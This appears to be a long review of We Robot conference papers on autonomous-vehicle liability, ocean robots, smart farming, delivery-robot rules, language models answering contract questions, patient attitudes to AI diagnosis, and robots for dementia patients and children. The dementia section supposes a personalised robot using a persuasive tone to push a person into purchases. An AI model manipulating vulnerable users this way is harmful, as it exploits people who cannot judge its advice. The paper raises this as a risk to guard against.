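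In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Other courts don't have to follow the verdict, but it shows that a court can hold the company that sold the system partly to blame even when the driver was inattentive.

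*Driving Into the Loop* draws on the systems' technical features, licensing rules and earlier work on automation, so it can't show how many crashes automation bias causes or whether the systems prevent more crashes than they cause. That balance probably varies by system. American insurers' researchers have found that automatic emergency braking with a warning cuts rear-end crashes by about half. A system that steers and keeps its distance for an hour encourages the driver to stop paying attention, whereas emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, does not. A law that treated both as "driver assistance" would not account for that difference.

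### Robots at sea

The field robotics panel, which Edward Tunstel moderated, covered robots in places with little regulatory oversight. In *Robots in the Ocean*, which won the emerging-scholar award, Annie Brett began by complaining that legal academics had asked only narrow questions about ocean robots, such as whether someone can claim a shipwreck by reaching it with a remote-controlled machine. In the abstract We Robot posted, she described robots that observe the ocean, mainly for scientists and militaries, and robots that alter it, for example by mining the seabed or removing waste. She concentrated on the second group because little international law covers them.

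Brett's main example is The Ocean Cleanup, an organisation that collects floating plastic. It deployed a prototype despite scientists' warnings, and by her account the device was beyond repair after six months. She proposed a modified form of environmental impact review, which requires people planning a project to assess its likely effects before going ahead. Her version draws on land-based environmental law and writing about geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate. It would allow experiments but provide oversight of any that might permanently change an ecosystem.

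The example is a better argument for review than for a special law for robots. The 2018 prototype was a floating barrier about 600 metres long that drifted with the wind and waves, and it would have escaped regulation just as easily without electronics. It also broke too early to show much about how a working machine would affect marine life. Governments have since adopted a general rule in the United Nations treaty on the high seas, in force since January 2026. It requires member states to screen activities under their control that may have more than a minor or passing effect on the marine environment. This is close to what Brett asked for, though the state responsible for a project also decides whether it may proceed.

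Brett (2022), in *Regulating the Autonomous Ocean*, looked at a wider range of craft and found the law "a mess". She accused the US Coast Guard of using loopholes to justify abandoning many of its own autonomous vessels at sea. She also noted that regulators were preparing for large autonomous cargo ships in the 2030s and 2040s, while smaller craft were already common.

It is still unclear whether many of these small craft are legally vessels. In a debate reported in Autonomy Global's *Maritime Autonomy's Legal Crossroads*, the maritime lawyer Alan Weigel explained that most rules on safety, crewing, collisions and liability apply only to "vessels", which lawmakers defined with crewed ships in mind. A tiny survey craft may fall outside those definitions, or it may count as a vessel and break rules that presume a crew. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, has also found that American shipping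 law generally presumes people on board and in control.

### Smart farming and women smallholders

de Beer, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Farming and Governing AI in East Africa*, studied machines at an earlier stage. They wrote that robots were "on their way" to East African farms. Smart farming already includes sensors that track soil and livestock, and drones and satellites that watch crops from above, as Foster's *Vegetal AI Ethics* describes. The team read the research and policy literature, along with plans by national governments, the African Union and the United Nations, and identified four assumptions in it:

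- **Techno-optimism:** the new machines will raise yields and reduce poverty.
- **Ahistoricism:** planners can ignore the past, including colonial rule and the Green Revolution, an earlier campaign to raise yields through technology that underperformed in Africa.
- **Ownership:** knowledge about farming is something a company can own.
- **Human exceptionalism:** plants are objects for people to manage.

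The ownership assumption leads to the paper's most practical worry. Suppose a woman with a small farm knows from long experience which seeds survive a dry year. A company's sensors record what she plants and how it grows, and the company builds the pattern into software that it sells to her neighbours. She gets nothing, because the company treated her knowledge as free to take and its software as property. Grossman notes in *Plausible diversions* that most of the region's small farmers are black women, and she compares the problem with the rights John Deere and Monsanto claim over seeds and knowledge that once belonged to farmers.

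In the published article, *Smart farming and artificial intelligence in East Africa* (2023), Foster and colleagues also argue that plants are "smart" beings with their own ways of knowing. Many readers will find that hard to accept, but they can still agree that a company shouldn't take a farmer's knowledge without paying for it.

Policy documents are good evidence of what promoters promise, but not of what happens on farms. *Digitalization of precision fertilization in East Africa*, a review of work from 2010 to 2024, found only fifteen studies that met its criteria. They reported better yields and efficiency, but also unreliable data, high costs, limited access and low digital literacy. Many women's immediate problem may be that they can't get the technology at all. The problem the conference paper describes could still affect them, since a satellite can map a field whose owner has no phone.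 Writing about Kenya in *Beyond the Tech-Hype About Smart Sensors*, Njuguna and Daum (2026) also want attention to move from the devices to the institutions that govern them.

### A law for delivery robots

In *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces*, Cindy Grimm and Kristen Thomasen (2021) offered the panel a method for writing rules in which they start from opposite ends and work towards the middle. Their example is sidewalk delivery robots.

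1. Write the ideal rule, without asking whether anyone can build a robot that obeys it.
2. Design the most elegant robot, without asking what the law requires.
3. Work out what technology the robot would need to obey the rule, what it would cost, and what happens when it fails.
4. Adjust the rule and the robot until the strongest possible protections still leave a product that a company can sell.
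5. If they never meet, treat the gap as a research problem for both lawyers and engineers.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. A robot with imperfect sensors can stop and block the sidewalk whenever their readings are unclear, or it can keep going and sometimes break the law. If it does, an inspector may be unable to tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor or the designer's deliberate choice.

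People at the previous day's workshop had already tried something similar with a draft law that Hartzog gave them. It came from an imaginary city council that wanted to control delivery robots without banning them. The table lists the draft law's rules beside the problems Grossman reports in *Is the juice worth the squeeze?*

| Draft rule | Problem or question |
|---|---|
| Every robot needs a permit | What does it cost, who can afford it, and when does the city revoke it? Should the city limit how many robots operate in one area? |
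| No faster than 15 miles an hour on sidewalks, roads and bike lanes | That speed is dangerous on a crowded sidewalk and in some bike lanes |
| No contact with anyone except the recipient | How does the robot know who the recipient is? |
| Stay 12 feet apart | Who has right of way on a narrow path? |
| Move away from assistive devices and make its presence known by sound | How does it recognise such a device, and how much noise should people tolerate? |
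| Collect only the data it needs, and none from inside homes without consent | If someone must know where every robot is, what happens to all that tracking data? |
| Detect faces for safety, but never use facial recognition | Would it need a fingerprint scanner to identify the recipient? |

Several of the rules conflict with each other. To give a wheelchair more room, the robot has to recognise it, which may require more sensors and so increase the risk to privacy. Grimm argued that every new capability involves a trade-off like this. More equipment does not guarantee good behaviour either. Starship's delivery robots carry ten cameras, eight ultrasonic sensors, GPS and radar, but one still drove into a canal.

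Grimm instead suggests making the task easier. Her apple-picking robots work in orchards where growers have pruned the trees to suit them, but do much worse in her own backyard. She calls adapting the environment in this way building a "tunnel" for the robot. Similarly, a delivery robot doesn't need to identify the recipient if the customer unlocks its lid with a code. But Dobbe and Gilbert criticise such tunnels as rubblization. Pruning an orchard makes some work for the grower, whereas clearing a lane on a public sidewalk takes space from people who never ordered anything.

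Real laws have varied widely. Pennsylvania allowed delivery robots to travel at 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas in 2020, so the draft's figure of 15 was plausible. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance allowed only testing, in certain industrial districts, at up to 3 miles an hour and with a person nearby. It also limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine, which answers the workshop's question about density.

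McNamara (2026) reported in *Am I the only one who hates delivery robots?*, a *Los Angeles Times* column, that by April 2026 Long Beach had paused delivery robots while officials worked out rules, and Glendale was about to do the same. McNamara listed Chicago, Toronto and San Francisco as cities with bans, though San Francisco's ordinance allowed a few tests.

McNamara had also seen the workshop's narrow-path problem. Two robots from the company Coco met head-on outside a café and stood there for minutes. Several people had to step into the street, and others, including her husband, who uses a cane, had to edge around the robots. The draft's 12-foot rule would not have resolved the standoff, because it doesn't specify which robot should back up.

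Even when nothing goes wrong, people may be doing part of the robot's work. *Encountering autonomous robots on public streets*, a study based on video recordings, found that robots get through because people make way for them, often with hardly a glance. A company that counts only completed deliveries will miss that work. Hartzog's last question to the workshop was whether the benefits are worth the burdens, and a city can't answer it without counting what pedestrians give up.

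## Tests and surveys, and guidance on robots for patients and children

Two of the remaining papers are based on measurements. Noam Kolt asked a language model 200 questions about contracts and graded its answers. Christopher Robertson and five co-authors surveyed 2,675 people on whether they would let an AI system diagnose them. The last two papers, one on robots for people with dementia and one on robots for children, offer guidance to the people who build and regulate such robots.

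### Can a language model read the terms of service?

In *Predicting Consumer Contracts* (2021), Kolt tested whether GPT-3, the model demonstrated at the conference, could answer plain questions about contracts. Hardly anyone reads the contracts they accept online. Kolt cites research in which at most about two in a thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. A program that could answer questions about a contract would therefore be useful, above all to people who can't afford a lawyer. Meg Mitchell, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, was the discussant. The results below come from the version published in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Volume 37, Number 1* (2022).

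GPT-3 is now an old model, but Kolt's design addresses the still-relevant problem that a model can answer a question about a document correctly without using the document.

Kolt took the terms of service of 20 of the most-visited American websites in November 2020 and wrote ten yes/no questions about each. One was "Can I sue Zoom in a small claims court?", and the correct answer was yes. As Kolt (2022) explains in an appendix, GPT-3 could not process a whole contract, so he gave it an excerpt for each question, averaging about 450 words. He asked each question once, separately, and set the model to give its most probable answer every time.

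GPT-3 got 77% right. Kolt compared that score with three baselines:

- **Random guessing** would get 50% right on average.
- **Always answering "no"** would get 55%, because "no" was the correct answer to 110 of the 200 questions.
- **Withholding the contract** gave 60.5%. Kolt asked GPT-3 the same questions without showing it the excerpts.

The third baseline matters most because GPT-3 could answer some questions correctly without the excerpts. Its training data included a vast collection of web pages, probably with many companies' terms of service among them. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as whether YouTube takes responsibility for links to other companies' websites. GPT-3 answered 121 questions correctly without the excerpts and 154 with them. That gain of 16.5 percentage points is good evidence that it used the text.

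The score varied with whom the relevant clause favoured.

| Clause favours | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 110 | 92 | 83.6% |
| Neither side | 45 | 35 | 77.8% |
| The consumer | 45 | 27 | 60.0% |

One question was "Are there any potential exceptions which would allow me to copy a Disney product?" GPT-3 answered no, but the correct answer was yes, because Disney's terms allow copying with its consent. Disney may seldom consent, but a user who trusted GPT-3's answer would not ask for permission.

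A wrong answer does less harm if the model also indicates low confidence. GPT-3 gives each possible next word a probability, so Kolt could measure its confidence by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Overall, its confidence was higher when its answers were right. He found no such relationship on the pro-consumer questions, so a consumer could not have avoided wrong answers there by ignoring low-confidence ones.

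To check whether the pro-consumer questions were simply harder, Kolt used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one factor relates to a result while holding others constant. He scored each answer by the model's confidence, with a positive score if the answer was right and a negative one if it was wrong. He held constant the length and readability of the excerpt, the overlap in wording between question and contract, and whether the question named the company. On the simplest measure of confidence, the average score was about 20, and pro-consumer questions still scored about 17 points below neutral ones. Questions that named the company scored about 15 points higher, perhaps because the name helped GPT-3 use information about that company from its training data.

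Kolt suggests that the model may have picked up a bias from its training data, since companies' lawyers write most consumer contracts. The rest of the excerpt, which usually favours the company, may also have skewed its answers. The law professor David Hoffman suggested to him that companies may have learned to write the clauses that favour them more clearly because they have had to defend those clauses in court.

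The regression doesn't account for whether the correct answer was yes or no, which could also explain the result. If GPT-3 tended to answer "no" and pro-consumer clauses more often called for "yes", it would look biased against consumers. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 also wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether Instructure, an education software company, could back up a user's data without asking. With only 45 pro-consumer questions, a rough calculation puts the true gap between pro-company and pro-consumer questions anywhere from 8 to 40 points. There probably was a gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

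Kolt then rewrote all 200 questions in more formal language. "Am I allowed to be paid for writing a Wikipedia article" became "Are Wikipedia contributors permitted to receive payment in respect of their contributions". Accuracy fell to 68.5% with the contract excerpts and to 54.5% without them, so the excerpts still added 14 points. The formal wording seems mainly to have hurt GPT-3's ability to guess or recall the answer from the question alone.

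Kolt wrote and classified the questions himself, and he acknowledges that another lawyer might answer some of them differently. Every question had an answer in the contract, so the test could not show whether GPT-3 would make up an answer when the contract didn't contain one. Kolt also chose the excerpts, whereas a consumer with a whole contract would first have to find the right passage or use a model that could find it.

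### Newer models and missing clauses

Newer models can process whole contracts, and Hoffman, in *Contract MadLibs*, describes a harder test that he and Yonathan Arbel gave them in 2026. They took real agreements, including one between a bottle maker and a tea company, and hid one negotiated clause in each. They described a dispute that the clause would have settled and asked people and models to pick the missing clause from four options. Random guessing would get 25% right. About 465 members of the public got roughly half right, and a group of leading language models got 88%.

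Hoffman and Arbel also withheld the contract, as Kolt had done, and the models still scored 68%. Much of their success therefore came from general information about what such deals usually contain. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, which is further evidence that the models' answers also depended on the text.

In a larger test on 119 commercial contracts, the models scored 87% overall. They scored at least 95% on standardised documents such as promissory notes, but only 61% on indemnification clauses, which parties often negotiate heavily. In these clauses, one side agrees to cover the other's losses. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed the usual market arrangement. Checking one model's answers against another's would not have caught those errors.

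Lawyers made the same kind of mistake. They scored 37.5% on the bottle contract, compared with 61.6% for the public, because many chose the arrangement they knew to be normal in the industry.

These results make Kolt's first explanation more plausible. Clauses that protect the consumer are unusual in contracts written by a company's lawyers, and newer models still fail on unusual clauses. But Hoffman and Arbel tested business agreements, so they did not measure whether today's models still do worse on consumers' rights. Their task also differed from Kolt's because the answer was missing from the page, so the two accuracy figures can't be compared directly. A consumer who asks a current model about a contract will probably get a much better answer than from GPT-3, but should be most careful when the answer is that a right does not exist.

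### Would patients choose an AI diagnosis?

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) studied what makes patients accept or refuse a diagnosis by AI, and published the results in *PLOS Digital Health* as *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*. In the abstract for We Robot, the same team (Bergstrand, Findley and colleagues, 2021) had reported 20 interviews and a sample of 2,600 people. The published figures are 24 interviews and 2,675 people.

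The researchers interviewed patients from clinics in Tucson, Arizona, in 2020. They asked each patient to imagine feeling tired and achy and needing a second opinion on possible leukemia. The patient could see a cancer specialist, go to a more accurate AI laboratory, or pay $1,000 to do both. Most chose only the specialist. Several thought a human doctor would better fit the treatment to their situation, and some were confident that God would work through human physicians.

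With so few patients, most of them over 50, the interviews served mainly to prepare the survey, which the polling company YouGov ran in early 2021. YouGov included more Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents than a representative sample would contain, so that the researchers could compare groups. Each person read a story in which a family doctor offered a choice between Dr. Williams, a specialist, and Med-X, a clinic where an AI system did the whole analysis. Both options cost the patient the same.

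After weighting the answers to match the US population, the researchers found that 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI clinic. They call this substantial resistance to AI, though it could equally be called an almost even split. Respondents were also told that Med-X would add the patient's data, with identifying details removed, to its system, but were told nothing similar about Dr. Williams. Some may therefore have chosen the specialist because they didn't want to share their data, not because they distrusted AI. Data sharing is also the concern behind Tschider's paper on the same panel.

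The experiment is more informative about what changes people's minds. The researchers wrote two versions of each of eight details in the story and randomly assigned which version each person read, so a difference in choices between the groups is good evidence that the detail caused it.

They report the effects as odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who choose something divided by the number who don't. If 40 people in 100 choose the AI clinic, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.48 raises the odds to about 0.99, or about 50 people in 100. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means fewer people choose AI.

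| Detail that varied | Odds ratio for choosing AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor says studies have proved the AI more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | Yes |
| A trained counsellor at the AI clinic interviews the patient for 45 minutes | 1.27 | Yes |
| The doctor recommends the AI clinic to all patients, and appointments are available | 1.25 | Yes |
| The AI tailors its advice using 36 measurements | 1.11 | No |
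| Designers have tested the AI to prevent racial bias | 1.10 | No |
| Designers have tested the AI to prevent financial bias | 1.10 | No |
| The suspected illness is leukemia or sleep apnea | 0.98 | No |
| The doctor will explain the results and form a final opinion | 0.88 | No |

The doctor's recommendation is a nudge, since it steers the patient but leaves the choice open. It combines the doctor's endorsement with the convenience of an available appointment, so the survey can't show which of them worked.

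The last row surprised Robertson and colleagues most. They had expected people to accept AI more readily if their own doctor would have the final say. But in the story the doctor promised to explain the results "from either clinic". This made Dr. Williams's diagnosis more reassuring too, so it gave people no particular reason to choose the AI. The result is therefore only weak evidence that patients don't care whether a doctor supervises the machine.

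### Which patients were more reluctant

Political conservatives were less likely than everyone else to choose AI (odds ratio 0.65), as were people who considered religion important (0.64) and older people. People with more education were more likely to choose it. These are associations, because researchers can't randomly assign people's politics or religion.

Compared with White respondents, Black respondents had an odds ratio of 0.73 and Native Americans 1.37, after adjustment for how much people trusted their doctors, hospitals and AI companies. Without that adjustment, the ratios were 0.84 and 1.26, and neither was statistically significant. The adjustment probably matters because Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to trust AI companies, and Native Americans were less likely. The 0.73 therefore compares Black and White respondents with similar levels of trust. The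 Native American group was the smallest, and it was older and more conservative than Native Americans generally.

Telling respondents that an AI system had been checked for racial bias had no clear effect, either overall or among Black respondents. The survey therefore gives little support for advertising such checks to persuade more Black patients to accept AI. However, a single sentence in a story may be too little to overcome a long history of mistreatment, and a real hospital could offer more evidence.

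### What an imagined illness can't show

The survey respondents were not waiting for a diagnosis. A frightened patient might stay with a familiar doctor or take whichever appointment came first. Robertson and colleagues suspect that real patients would be even more open to their doctor's influence, but their data can't confirm it. Respondents whose story described the AI as more accurate also had to accept that claim, whereas a real patient could doubt it or ask for the studies.

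The researchers departed from their published plan in one respect. They had intended to exclude anyone with experience of the illness in the story, but they kept the 998 people who had such experience in the main analysis and accounted for it. The effects of the experiment were similar when they excluded these people.

The choice between a doctor and a machine may be unrealistic, since a doctor can use AI and still make the diagnosis. Robertson and colleagues cite small earlier studies suggesting that patients may accept AI if human physicians stay in control. The survey did not offer a specialist who used AI, and some people who chose Dr. Williams might have accepted one.

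### Robots for people with dementia and for children

A person with dementia may be unable to judge a robot's advice or remember having agreed to use the robot. Alyssa Kubota, Maryam Pourebadi and colleagues addressed this problem in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, which they presented on the health panel that Michelle Johnson moderated. They drew on experience with robots already used in dementia care. These robots can keep people company, help with daily tasks and lead memory exercises.

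A robot is more useful if it adapts to the person, for instance by making an exercise easier as their memory declines. Kubota and her co-authors warn that this personalisation can also threaten a person's safety and independence, deepen their isolation, or make them easier to manipulate. For example, a robot that learns which tone of voice persuades someone to take their medicine could use the same tone to persuade them to buy something. They recommend that designers and lawmakers build in protections, and they discuss how a robot could obtain meaningful consent and who should be responsible if it hurts someone. Consent is especially difficult because a person may agree to a robot in the early stages of dementia but be frightened by it later, when their earlier agreement is a poor guide to what they want.

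Children raise a similar problem, although their ability to decide for themselves grows with time. We Robot gave a full session to *Social Robots and Children's Fundamental Rights*, by Vicky Charisi, Selma Šabanović, Urs Gasser and Randy Gomez, with Veronica Ahumada-Newhart as discussant. Social robots are machines designed to interact with people, for example by talking or playing. The authors recommend a framework with four components, based on children's fundamental rights, for studying and developing such robots and introducing them into children's lives.

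A developer who starts from children's rights has to ask a wider range of questions. A toy robot can pass every physical safety test and still record a child's private conversations. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, the main international statement of these rights, covers privacy, play and a child's right to be heard, as well as protection from harm. These rights can conflict, as when a child tells a robot a secret that a parent would want to know. The convention has less legal force in the United States, the only UN member that has not ratified it, so an American company would mostly follow such a framework by choice.
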